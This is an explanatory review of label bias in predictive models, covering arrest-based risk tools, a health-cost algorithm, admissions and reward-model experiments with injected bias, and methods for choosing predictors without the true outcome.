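Police arrested Black heroin suppliers about 2.6 times as often as White ones, relative to the deliveries reported. (Beckett gives the ratio as 2.8, but the counts in the report's tables yield 2.6.) The estimate has weaknesses, since only 47% of the people approached completed the survey, and it took place in 2002, while the arrests date from January 1999 to April 2001. In a follow-up with the same title, Beckett put the Black share of delivery arrests at 67% for 2005–2006, so at least the overall pattern persisted.

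These figures concern race, but the candidate predictor in the county study is a place. The Seattle work also has some evidence about places. Observers in the Broadway area of Capitol Hill, where most sellers were White, counted 394 drug transactions in 40 hours. Beckett reports that the police largely ignored such markets and concentrated on racially diverse ones downtown. But the 2004 report doesn't list the concentration of resources in the city's West Precinct among the primary causes of the racial disparity, while the 2006 article lists the concentration of police in racially mixed areas as one cause of the disparity. Gaston et al. (2023) say that researchers who study arrest disparities often struggle to separate a suspect's race from the place.

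(The article by Stanford HAI on the kitchen-sink paper describes a study of one city's policing as involving White citizens who are "just as likely to re-offend." The Seattle researchers measured drug deliveries, not reoffending.)

Other criminologists have disputed the Seattle findings. Beckett and colleagues concluded that neither crime rates nor calls for police assistance determined the department's priorities. Engel, Smith and Cullen (2012) reconsidered both explanations in *Race, Place, and Drug Enforcement*. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Drugs, Racial Bias, and Academic Discord*, they found that factors unrelated to race can explain much of the disparity.

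This dispute matters less for the choice of predictors than it might seem. Police may have a neutral reason to concentrate on an area, such as more complaints from its residents, but a dealer there is still more likely to be arrested than a dealer elsewhere, so the label error still varies with the area.

After using mobile phone data to adjust for driving behavior, Cai and colleagues estimate that a police beat where 75% of residents are non-White has about 20% more speeding stops, on average across ten cities, than one where 75% are White. The difference varies widely by city. Their coefficients imply that the mostly non-White beat would have nearly three times as many stops in Mesa, Arizona, but about 45% fewer in Houston. A developer therefore can't assume that the label error has the same direction in one city as in another. The driving data are also newer than some of the stops, since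 they come from 2019 and early 2020, while Mesa's stops date from 2014 to 2016.

*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, suggests that the error may even be in the opposite direction for violent crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite it as evidence that the relation between offending and arrest isn't random. A label that counts every kind of rearrest combines these different errors, so its overall error depends on how many of the rearrests are for drugs, traffic offenses and violence.

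### A health score trained on spending

The medical case study starts from a well-known audit, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complex needs extra help from nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are limited, so health systems use commercial risk scores to find candidates. Industry estimates suggest that such tools score about 200 million people a year.

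The researchers obtained one such algorithm's scores for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at an academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the program. The hospital asked the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider the program for them.

The algorithm predicted next year's medical costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 the next year and White patients cost $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. The paper suggests possible reasons for this, including transport, competing demands from work or child care, discrimination,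 and lower trust in the health system.

The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally sick. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of patients above it from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The same data show why a developer has to compare people who are alike on the retained predictors. Overall, Black patients cost more than White patients ($8,442 compared with $7,540 a year) because they were sicker, but they cost less than White patients who were equally sick.

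The algorithm did not use race, so leaving it out had not been enough to prevent the bias. It did use detailed past costs and insurance type, and predictors like these can carry the same label error. Obermeyer and colleagues changed the label instead. They trained three models with the same predictors, again without race, and looked at the patients whom each model placed in the top 3%:

| Label used for training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
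|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on conditions found about 40% more of the chronic illness than the model trained on total costs. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the audit on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with costs. This label reduced the bias by 84%, which they measured as the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients compared with White patients with the same scores.

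### Fewer predictors with the same label

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released to ask whether the choice of predictors matters when a health system can train a model only on spending.

Their full model has 150 predictors, covering each patient's current health, past medical spending, age, sex and race. The reduced model keeps only the 128 that describe current health. Both predict next year's costs. The researchers then filled a hypothetical program with the highest-scoring patients and counted how many had at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

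The reduced model enrolled more of these high-need patients and more Black patients than the full model at every program size in the chart, up to about 20,000 places. The researchers explain that the reduced model prioritizes patients with high expected needs, whereas the full model prioritizes patients with high expected spending, who are disproportionately White.

Stanford HAI's article says that the reduced model puts immediate medical need ahead of future costs. That describes the effect, but both models predict future costs, and the reduced one does so from health alone. If two patients have the same diagnoses, but one received $20,000 of care last year and the other received none, the full model predicts higher spending for the first patient and is probably right. The reduced model gives both the same score. If the first patient's spending came mostly from better access to care, equal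 scores are closer to the truth about need. If it came from a more severe form of the same illness, the reduced model loses useful information. In these data, dropping the 22 predictors together did more good than harm.

This is stronger evidence than the county study, because the researchers did not choose how the true outcome relates to the predictors. It still has several limits.

The data are synthetic. Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish real patient records, so they used software to generate artificial ones with similar statistical relations. The 2023 preprint by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues described the artificial records as having the same conditional distributions as the originals, while the published paper says only that the distributions "approximate" the original ones. Whether a predictor helps depends on these relations. If the copying weakened the link between past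 spending and later illness, for example, past spending would look less useful than it is. Running the comparison on the original records would show whether the copying affected the result.

The researchers also removed all 22 predictors at once, so the result doesn't show that a health system should drop any particular one, such as race, age or past spending. As in the earlier example with two predictors, a useful variable can belong to a set that makes predictions worse overall. Age seems likely to be useful, since older people tend to have more chronic disease as well as higher bills. Returning the predictors to the model one at a time would show which of them make its predictions worse, and the public data make this test possible.

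The researchers also did not check whether their theorem's conditions hold for these predictors. The opposite-sign condition can't cover a set of 22 predictors, but the data contain both spending and later illness, so one could estimate the covariance term in Theorem 1 directly. The case study gives one example in which dropping predictors improved the selection, but it doesn't test whether the theory can be used to predict when this will happen.

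A count of diagnosed diseases is itself a proxy for need, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. In the original data, Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year compared with 4.94) despite being sicker. If the records miss more of Black patients' illnesses, the count understates the benefit of a model that enrolls more Black patients.

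But the same weakness could also make the reduced model look better than it is. Its predictors come from this year's health records, and a disease recorded this year is likely to be recorded next year too. A patient whose illness is missing from both years' records appears healthy in both the model's inputs and the test data.

Laboratory results and vital signs provide a partial check on the diagnosis counts, because they don't depend on how doctors code a diagnosis. Among patients with equal scores from the commercial algorithm, Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function, and more severe diabetes and anemia. The difference in need therefore did not come only from the diagnosis counts. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did not repeat their comparison with these measurements. Doing so would show whether the reduced model also finds more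 of the patients with the most severe disease.

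## What happens when bias is added to labels on purpose?

The county study used real labels and simulated true outcomes. Researchers can instead take labels that they are willing to treat as true, alter them by a known rule, train models on the altered labels, and score the predictions against the originals. The original label is the true outcome Y, the altered one is the proxy label Y′, and the alteration is the label error S. Because the researchers know S for every person, they can measure the models' error on the true outcome directly. They can also vary the amount of bias while keeping the people and predictors the same.

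### An advantage for men

Isley, Gaebler and Goel's admissions study uses 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy from the 2025–2026 cycle. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, with most scores between 10 and 17, and the researchers treated these scores as the true outcome. For each applicant, they drew a random number with an average of *a* and a standard deviation of 1. They added it to the score if the applicant was a man and subtracted it if the applicant was a woman, so the altered labels favor men by an extra 2*a* points on average. They varied *a* from 0 to 2.5, so the largest added gap averages 5 points.

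Most of an application is text: a resume, transcripts, three letters of recommendation, and essays. To use text in a statistical model, developers often convert it into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a document. Similar documents get similar lists, but nobody defines what each number stands for. The researchers used 250 numbers for each of the four document types, added some structured data, and left out gender. They fitted ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, to the altered scores.

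Leaving out gender made very little difference because a model could predict applicants' gender from the embeddings almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.6%. As the advantage grew, the share of women among the top 20% of applicants fell steeply, to almost zero at a = 2.5. The average original score of this top 20% also fell, because men with lower original scores replaced women with higher ones.

### How the advantage reaches the predictions

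Let π be the probability that an applicant is a man, given the predictors in the model. The label error averages +a for men and −a for women, so among people with the same predictors it averages

aπ − a(1 − π) = a(2π − 1).

A model trained on the altered scores predicts what it would have predicted if trained on the original scores, plus this amount. If the predictors contain no information about gender, π is the same for everybody, and so is the amount added. If they identify gender exactly, the prediction rises by a points for each man and falls by a points for each woman.

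Isley and colleagues tested the formula with an audit. A language model produced a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns, titles, and details such as fraternity or sorority membership. The audit bias is the average prediction for the male versions minus the average for the female versions. The audit bias should equal, according to the formula, that of a model trained on the original scores plus 2a times the difference in π between the versions. The difference in π was 0.91 for the embeddings, close to the maximum of 1.

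The model trained on the original scores had an audit bias of −0.64 (±0.56), so it favored the female version of the same application. At a = 2.5, the formula gives 2 × 2.5 × 0.91 − 0.64, or about 3.9 points in favor of the male version. The measured audit bias broadly followed the formula as a increased.

Redacting the text before computing the embeddings, for example by changing "he" and "she" to "they," doesn't remove all the information about gender. The researchers could still predict gender after redaction with an AUC of 81.3%, presumably from differences in what men and women write about and how others describe them. A model that uses redacted text is certain to pass the audit, because redaction makes the two versions identical. But the model can still learn part of the advantage, because π still differs between real men and real women.

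### Replacing the text with a rubric

The researchers propose describing each application by a fixed list of features that matter for admission, which they call a rubric embedding. They started from the admissions officers' scoring guide and revised the list with the officers over several rounds. The final list has 396 features, of which 335 come from transcripts, 39 from letters, 14 from essays and 8 from resumes. They include grades in particular courses, the strength of a recommender's endorsement, and time spent working in different sectors. A language model, GPT-5 mini, extracted the values from the documents. Gender is not one of the features, and the AUC for predicting it from the rubric was only 61.7%.

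The comparison includes a "kitchen sink" model, which uses both the rubric and the text embeddings. Theorem 1 applies to this model and the rubric model, because one has all the other's predictors and more. (It doesn't apply directly to the rubric model and the model with embeddings alone, since neither set of predictors contains the other.)

The kitchen-sink and embedding models had lower errors than the rubric model when tested on the altered scores, but the rubric model had the lowest error on the original scores. A developer who had only the altered scores would therefore have chosen one of the worse models.

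At every level of male advantage, the rubric model also admitted the class with the best gender balance and the highest average original score. It outperformed the embedding, kitchen-sink and redacted models, as well as two other remedies, marginalization and orthogonalization. Its audit bias was close to zero throughout. The rubric model was competitive, but not always the best, on the admitted students' earlier grades and standardized test scores.

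### Why the rubric is enough

Isley and colleagues explain the reversal with a causal argument. Officers score applicants almost entirely on what the rubric records. Among applicants with the same rubric features X, the remaining text should therefore be unrelated to the original score (the rubric "screens off" the text from the score). Adding the text embeddings as predictors then cannot reduce the error on the true outcome, and may increase it.

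Because the researchers chose the label error themselves, the exact condition also gives the size of the damage. This takes one more step of algebra, which the paper does not include. Write π₁ for the probability of a male applicant given the rubric and the embeddings, and π₀ for the probability given the rubric alone. Adding the embeddings changes the best prediction of the label error by 2a(π₁ − π₀). If the embeddings add nothing about the true score, the change in squared error is

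Δ = 4a² · E[(π₁ − π₀)²].

Suppose half of the applicants are men, the embeddings identify gender exactly, and the rubric contains no information about it. Then π₁ − π₀ is always +0.5 or −0.5, and Δ is a². Adding the embeddings raises the squared error on the original scores by 0.25 if the advantage is half a point and by 6.25 if it is 2.5 points, and lowers the squared error on the altered scores by the same amounts. The real figures would be a little smaller because the rubric does contain some information about gender.

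The paper includes one direct check of whether the rubric screens off the text. Among applicants with the same rubric features, men's original scores were 0.17 points higher than women's, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.41, which is consistent with no difference. Even if the difference is real, gender's true slope would be 0.17 and its error slope 2a, so a model trained on the altered scores should still exclude gender once a is above 0.085. At the top of the confidence interval, the threshold would be about 0.2, which is still far below most of the advantages tested.

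That check covers only gender, though, and the text could contain other information that the officers used. Some of the rubric model's lead could also come from having fewer predictors rather than from the biased labels. The embeddings add about 1,000 predictors to a dataset of 1,112 people, and estimating that many weights can make predictions less accurate, even with a penalty on large coefficients.

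A more serious reservation is that the researchers built the rubric from the guide that officers follow when they produce the scores, and looked for missing features when a preliminary model's scores differed sharply from the officers' judgment. This made them very likely to find that the rubric screens off the text. An employer who wants to predict job performance has no scoring guide for performance, and a list of what managers look for may leave out much of what makes someone good at the job.

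A second test partly answers this. For students who enrolled in 2024, the researchers used first-year grades in core quantitative courses as the true outcome. They raised men's grade averages and lowered women's by up to 1 point on average, then trained models on the altered grades. The rubric models selected students with higher actual grades than the embedding models did, and the gender balance of their selections changed much less as the bias grew. Grades don't come from the admissions guide, so the rubric had no built-in advantage. But the test includes only admitted applicants who chose to attend.

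The main results also held with two other kinds of model, with a different embedding model, and when the added bias favored White applicants instead of men. In another check, the rubric model used random subsets of its 811 predictors (the rubric features, the structured data, and markers for missing values). The audit bias stayed near zero with as few as 81 predictors, but the quality of the admitted class rose with more predictors. Each extra rubric feature added information about the true score and very little about gender, so the kitchen-sink position was right here.

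### Bias that rewards something in the rubric

In all these tests, the added bias depended on a characteristic that the rubric leaves out. Isley and colleagues also tested a bias that favored applicants who had majored in business, economics or engineering and penalized everyone else. Most of the applicants with these majors were men, but the bias no longer depended directly on gender.

The rubric model again had an audit bias near zero and admitted more women than the embedding model. But this time the average original score of its admitted class fell as the advantage grew, eventually below that of the embedding model's class.

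Dropping predictors doesn't remove label error that the retained ones predict, and the applicant's major is retained. Using the rubric may even have made this error worse, because the rubric records the major explicitly and the researchers exempted the three favored majors from the penalty on large coefficients. The rubric model could therefore learn the whole unjustified reward for those majors. The embeddings describe the major less directly, so the embedding model probably learned less of the reward.

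The audit misses this problem because changing names and pronouns doesn't change anybody's major. In another of the paper's examples, a model may learn to undervalue public service if women do more of it and the labels are biased against women. Dropping public service can't be the solution, because it clearly belongs in a policy school's rubric.

### Flipped labels in seven datasets

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) used the same design on yes/no labels. It compared an advantaged group with a disadvantaged one in each of five tabular datasets and two medical image datasets. A "positive" label is the more desirable result for the person, such as a high income, no reoffense, or a detected disease that doctors can treat. The researchers changed a share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data, but not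 in the test data. The models did not receive group membership as a predictor, but could often infer it from the other predictors.

The main measure is the gap in true positive rates. A group's true positive rate is the share of its positive cases that the model predicts to be positive, and the gap is the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's. The table also gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that the model gets right. Random guessing has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

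| Outcome and groups | AUC for recovering the group | Gap with no flips | Gap with 20% flipped | Gap with all flipped | Balanced accuracy, no flips and all flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by gender | 93% | 8 | 21 | 55 | 77%, 73% |
| Income, by marital status | 99% | 36 | 43 | 63 | 77%, 75% |
| Reoffending, by race | 69% | 17 | 21 | 15 | 67%, 55% |
| Local violent crime, by race | 98% | 33 | 39 | 67 | 84%, 81% |
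| Employment, by race | 68% | 5 | 5 | 9 | 73%, 72% |
| Credit risk, by age | 79% | 7 | 10 | 25 | 66%, 70% |
| Chest X-rays, by gender | Over 99% | 1 | 9 | 48 | 64%, 59% |
| Skin conditions, by skin type | 89% | 9 | 16 | 28 | 73%, 70% |

The gaps, measured in percentage points, were largest where the group could be predicted almost perfectly from the other predictors, as we might expect from the formula with π. A model that can tell the groups apart can learn that positive results are rare in one of them.

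Ceccon and colleagues then removed predictors one at a time, each time choosing the one most strongly correlated with group membership, until a model could no longer predict the group better than chance. Flipping labels widened the gap less as the remaining predictors revealed less about the group, in both datasets they chart (income by gender and employment by race). The improvement was greater for income, where the predictors had initially revealed more. In a separate test on income by marital status, removing only the predictor most strongly correlated with group membership greatly reduced the gap.

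The removal experiments measure differences between groups, which can shrink while predictions get worse for everybody, so they don't show that removing predictors gives better predictions of the true outcome. The reoffending data, which come from the COMPAS risk tool, show how this can happen even when no predictors are removed. With all the disadvantaged group's positive labels flipped, the gap was slightly smaller than with none flipped, but the true positive rate had fallen from 85% to 22% for White defendants and from 68% to 7% for Black defendants. The model could not separate the groups well, so the false labels lowered its predictions for both. In the credit data, by contrast, the gap more than tripled while balanced accuracy was about the same or slightly higher.

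Dropping gender can close the gap between predictions for men and women and still make predictions of true income worse. In the income data, 31.3% of men and 11.4% of women have a high income. Suppose gender is the only predictor and a share f of the high-income women have flipped labels. The true slope is then 19.9 percentage points, and the error slope is f times 11.4 points, which is smaller for every possible f. By the exact condition, a model that uses gender therefore has a lower squared error on true income than one that ignores it, even when the labels show no high-income women at all. Dropping gender would still close the gap completely, because everyone would get the same prediction.

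In the reoffending data, 60.9% of White defendants and 47.7% of Black defendants have no recorded reoffense, so the true slope is only 13.2 points. The error slope is f times 47.7 points, so a model with race as its only predictor should exclude it once f is above about 28%. With other predictors in the model, both thresholds would change. But removing predictors did more to limit the gap in the income data, where group membership is also more predictive of the true outcome.

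### Biased preferences in language-model training

Developers train language models partly on preference judgments, in which a person or another model picks the better of two responses. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and developers use its scores to select or encourage responses during training. The preference is a proxy label for response quality. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) applied the rubric method to this setting and tested it with gender bias added to the labels.

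In their task, a language model reads a description of a person and recommends one of two occupations. Women hold at least 90% of the positions in one and at most 10% in the other. Each description appears once with a woman's name and once with a man's. The researchers collected preferences between the two recommendations, then flipped each preference that went against the gender stereotype with probability q, which they varied from 0 to 1. At q = 1, every label favored the stereotypical occupation.

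They trained five neural reward models on these labels, all of which read the response text directly. They also fitted a rubric-based reward, which is a weighted sum of 89 scored behaviors. The behaviors come from a longer list based on the published constitution for Anthropic's model Claude. One of them is treating otherwise comparable people differently because of their demographics. Its score doesn't record which group benefits, so no weight on it can directly reward stereotyped choices over choices that go against the stereotype.

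Each reward was then used to select training responses for three open-weight language models. As q increased, the share of stereotyped recommendations rose substantially with the neural rewards but changed little with the rubric rewards. The same difference appeared when the trained models recommended movies, a task not included in the training.

However, the two kinds of reward were not trained on the same amount of biased data. The neural reward models learned from 400 altered preference pairs, after earlier training on other preference data. The rubric reward used 200 of these pairs together with about 600 unaltered rankings from other tasks, which may have diluted the bias. As in the study by Ceccon and colleagues, the outcome measures bias, here as the share of stereotyped recommendations. Gaebler and colleagues did not test whether the rubric reward picked better job recommendations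 for the people described.

### From added bias to real bias

Adding bias to labels can show that the mechanism works with real predictors. In the admissions data, nobody chose how strongly the essays and letters were related to gender, or how much they added to the rubric. But the experiment does not measure how biased any actual labels are. A program would have to find out in some other way whether its own scores favored men by 0.05 points or by 2. By the calculation above, whether to use gender-related predictors could depend on that difference.

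The effect of the bias depends on its form as well as its size. In the main admissions experiment, every man gets the same average advantage, whatever his qualifications. Real evaluators might favor men only in borderline cases or only in quantitative fields, or they might reward a confident writing style. In the test with college majors, when the bias moved to a feature inside the rubric, the rubric model went from selecting the best class to selecting a worse one than the embedding model did.

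The original labels may also contain errors. Ceccon and colleagues call their test data "unbiased" only in the sense that they did not alter them, and the reoffending labels still depend on which offenses came to official attention. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that the admissions scores may contain bias. If the 0.17-point difference between men and women with the same rubric features came from favoritism by the officers, a test against the original scores would treat it as a difference in merit and slightly understate the case for excluding gender. If officers unfairly rewarded a feature in the rubric, every model could learn to do the same, and the test would count this as accuracy.

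A developer also cannot infer the bias in a model's labels from its behavior. The embedding model favored women by 0.64 points when trained on unaltered scores, yet the researchers found no significant gender difference in those scores among applicants with the same rubric features. They suggest that the embeddings miss some relevant qualifications correlated with gender, so the model uses gender as a stand-in. By their formula, an added male advantage of about 0.35 would cancel this effect, and the audit would find no bias even though the labels favored men by an extra 0.7 points.

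The same ambiguity arises in a real case, Amazon's internal hiring algorithm, which penalized resumes containing words such as "women's." The model could have learned this penalty from biased hiring decisions in the training data, which most accounts blame. Isley and colleagues point out that it could also have learned the penalty from fair decisions if its predictors left out job-relevant features correlated with gender.

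## How can a developer decide without seeing the true outcome?

A developer can learn the proxy slope c from the training records, but not the true slope b, even with more records of the same kind. When both slopes are constant, though, the developer only needs to know whether b is above or below half of c.

### The break-even gap

Suppose police later rearrest 30% of people from a heavily policed area, compared with 20% of people from elsewhere with the same age and past record. The proxy slope is 10 percentage points, so the break-even value is 5 points. Dropping area as a predictor improves predictions of offending unless people from the heavily policed area offend at a rate more than 5 points higher than people from elsewhere with the same age and record.

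This assumes a linear model in which the rearrest gap is 10 points for every combination of age and record. If the gap varies, its average isn't enough to decide, as the earlier examples with two strata showed. Rearrest and offending must also be on the same scale, because doubling every prediction to allow for undetected crime would double the break-even value too. A developer who only wants to rank people needs the threshold for correlation instead.

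People who know the local police may find it easier to judge how unequally they detect offenses than how much people offend. Suppose there are no wrongful arrests, and police detect a share d of offenders elsewhere and r times that share in the heavily policed area. The true rates are then 20/d and 30/(rd) percent, and the true gap is (30/r − 20)/d points. Since police can't detect more than 100% of offenders, rd is at most 1, so a positive gap must be at least 30 − 20r points. That gives three ranges:

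| Detection ratio r | True gap | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | Above 5 points, whatever the value of d | Full |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | Positive, but may be above or below 5 points | Depends on d |
| Above 1.5 | Negative | Reduced |

At a ratio of 1.35, for example, the true gap is 4.4 points if police detect half of offenders elsewhere and 7.4 points if they detect 30%. The speeding study by Cai and colleagues suggests that such ratios vary widely between cities.

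*Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (2018) gives a related bound that also allows for false positives. The true risk ratio between two groups is at least the recorded ratio divided by the largest direct effect that group membership could have on the record. Here the recorded ratio is 1.5. If living in the heavily policed area raises the chance of a record by at most 20% for people who behave the same way, the true ratio is at least 1.25. The developer still needs an estimate of the overall offending rate to convert this ratio into points.

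### Measuring the true outcome for some people

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest several ways to learn about the true outcome. The most direct is to measure it for a subset of the population. Even a subset too small to train a model may be large enough to choose between two existing models.

The developer compares the models person by person. For each person in the subset, the difference in squared error is

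(Y − h)² − (Y − g)²,

where h is the full model's prediction and g the reduced model's. The average difference estimates Δ, and a positive average favors the reduced model. This comparison doesn't require linear models or constant slopes, though the people in the subset should not have been in the training data.

How many people does it take? Zanger-Tishler and colleagues don't calculate this, but the covariances in their preprint are sufficient. In the arrest model with no relation between neighborhood and behavior (β = 0), Δ is 0.162. Each person's difference equals (h − g)(h + g − 2Y), the product of two normal variables with mean zero. The variance of such a product is the product of the two variances plus the square of the covariance, which here is 0.115 × 4.12 + 0.162², or about 0.50. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.707. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation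 divided by √n, so Δ is two standard errors from zero when

n = (2 × 0.707 / 0.162)² ≈ 76.

The number grows quickly as the gap shrinks:

| β | Gap in squared error | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.162 | 76 |
| 0.1 | 0.124 | 140 |
| 0.2 | 0.081 | 344 |
| 0.3 | 0.035 | 1,836 |
| 0.35 | 0.012 | About 15,400 |

The standard deviation barely changes between rows, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample size needed. The largest samples are needed when the gap is smallest, which is also when a wrong choice does the least harm.

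These are minimum figures. With 76 people, the estimated gap would be less than two standard errors from zero about half the time. Raising the chance of a clear result to 80% takes about 150 people. Testing each model on a separate group would take about 690 people per group, because much of what makes a person hard to predict affects both models' errors and cancels when we compare the models on the same person.

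People who get the same prediction from both models contribute nothing to the comparison, so a developer with a small budget can sample more heavily where the predictions differ most. This works as long as everyone whose predictions differ has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the analysis weights people to account for those chances.

The subset must be random in this sense. Suppose the health system in the insurance example offers all eight patients a free examination to count their chronic conditions. The sicker patients with basic insurance can't take time off work, and the healthier patients with generous insurance see no need to come. The four who attend are:

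| Patient | Conditions (Y) | Reduced model | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60, basic | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Under 60, generous | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 60 or over, basic | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 60 or over, generous | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |

Among the patients who selected themselves, the full model appears perfect, with a mean squared error of 0 compared with 0.25 for the reduced model. Among all eight patients, however, the reduced model predicts better, with an error of 1.25 compared with 2 for the full model. Examining thousands of patients who selected themselves in the same way would still favor the full model and make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

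Selection can also distort estimates of the label's error rates. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes this problem in content moderation, where a language model labels posts. If the model makes more mistakes on risky, widely seen posts, error rates from a convenient validation set will be wrong for the posts people see, and so will any correction based on them. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) creates a similar problem to test evaluation methods. It makes labels scarcer for older patients, who have a higher risk in the simulation, while keeping the overall share of labeled patients about the same.

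A random sample can still fail if the measurement is poor. A medical examination can detect undiagnosed illnesses, but a survey about crime depends on people's willingness to admit offenses. If residents of heavily policed areas are more afraid to answer honestly, the survey's labels will also have errors related to Z.

### Simulating the true outcome

When nobody can measure the true outcome, a developer can simulate it under a range of assumptions, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did with the county's arrest records. The simulation requires the training data, a formula for the true outcome, and a believable range for the relation between that outcome and Z. If one model predicts better throughout the range, the developer can choose it. Otherwise, the simulation shows where in the range the better model changes, and the developer still has to argue that the true relation lies on one side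 of that point.

When b is close to c/2, a small change in the assumptions can change the choice of predictors. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) found a similar sensitivity when evaluating finished models. It examined how assumptions about errors in arrest records affect judgments about whether a risk tool is biased as a predictor of reoffending. In two criminal justice datasets, even small label biases could call those judgments into question.

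*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) warns that sensitivity analysis with unrealistic assumptions gives a false sense of security, and advises analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible. In the rearrest example, if we assume only that there are no wrongful arrests, the true offending rate could be anywhere from 30% to 100% in the heavily policed area and from 20% to 100% elsewhere. The true gap could then be anywhere from −70 to +80 points. The rearrest data alone therefore provide almost no evidence about which model is better, and any narrower range depends on what the developer knows or assumes about detection.

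A simulation can also mislead through the parts that stay fixed, such as the weight on past arrests in the county study.

### Reasoning about how the data arise

A developer can also reason about what causes the proxy label and the true outcome. To do this, the developer needs to know how the records are produced, for example who decides where police patrol or why some patients get more care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues advise particular caution with predictors that don't seem directly relevant to the risk, because these often add little information about the true outcome and may make predictions worse.

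This advice can be hard to apply. In the health-care study, the researchers treat past spending and demographics as the counterparts of neighborhood in the arrest model. But past spending is an earlier value of the proxy label, so it also resembles past arrests, which the arrest model keeps. The analogy alone therefore doesn't determine whether to drop past spending. The researchers could check their choice against data on later illness, but a developer without such data would have only the analogy.

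The argument is more convincing when people know how the true outcome came about, as they do in Isley and colleagues' admissions example, where a scoring guide underlies the rubric. Mikhaeil and colleagues instead build their assumptions about the label error into a statistical model.

### What deployed tools do

Official documents about risk tools in use give several reasons for including or excluding location and income, but none of the documents discussed here compares a predictor's relation to the true outcome with its relation to the proxy.

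The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide. Its nine factors cover age, criminal history, the current offense and past court appearances. Its original developer stated in the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) that it does not rely on race, ethnicity or geography. California Courts also list income, education, employment and home address among the information it does not use, and describe it as race- and gender-neutral.

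According to APPR, researchers analyzed about 750,000 cases to find the factors that best predicted missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests. For crime, they therefore judged the factors by the proxy label, arrests. Not all pretrial tools leave out location. The University of Michigan (2023) lists ZIP code or home address among the typical inputs.

Los Angeles County uses a model to identify child-abuse investigations that need closer supervision. The proxy label is whether a court process places the child in foster care within two years. Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2022) left out race, ethnicity and geography "based on feedback from community partners" (*Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*). In *Child abuse risk analysis tool flags families that need enhanced social services*, Los Angeles County DCFS says the reason was to avoid racial bias. All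 292 predictors come from child-welfare records, and 109 describe earlier allegations. If some families are more likely to be reported for the same conduct, leaving out geography doesn't remove that difference from the score.

In a July 2026 addendum, Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2026) report that the county has added its last regional office to the program. Since July 2025, three offices have also used low scores from the model to help find referrals that they might close without a full investigation. Staff in all three said that this sometimes flagged neglect referrals that did need investigating, typically when the family had little recorded history.

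The county may have the data for a better test. The researchers coded geography to check the model's performance, and the addendum uses deaths and near-deaths of children to evaluate the program. The researchers could train a second model that includes geography and compare how well the two models predict these outcomes, though such events are rare and capture only the most extreme harm.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used its Family Screening Tool since 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes it as still in use. The first version used records of welfare and food benefits. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, dropped these records from the second version because the data had changed and no longer matched the records used to build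 the model, not because of label bias. They kept several indicators based on a poverty rate, presumably that of the family's area, and one for whether Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, had paid for the child's birth.

The researchers acknowledged that label bias might lead the model to predict how the child-welfare system responds rather than the underlying danger, so they compared its scores with hospital records. Children with high-risk referrals had 1.73 times the odds of an injury visit and 1.46 times the odds of a visit for an abusive injury. As a check, they looked at cancer, which the scores should not predict, and found no clear relation overall. But for non-Black children, the odds of a cancer visit were 1.68 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.16 to 2.43. The scores may therefore partly reflect something other than danger, such as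 which families use that hospital. The hospital comparison also evaluated only the complete score. Repeating it with and without the poverty indicators would come much closer to showing whether those indicators belong in the model.

In discussion groups described in a research summary by Allegheny County DHS (2024), parents, lawyers, social workers and others said that such models should not use ZIP codes or demographic factors. The county says these concerns appear unjustified, citing evidence that its tool reduced racial gaps in screening. That evidence concerns the tool as a whole and doesn't show whether location improves its predictions of harm.

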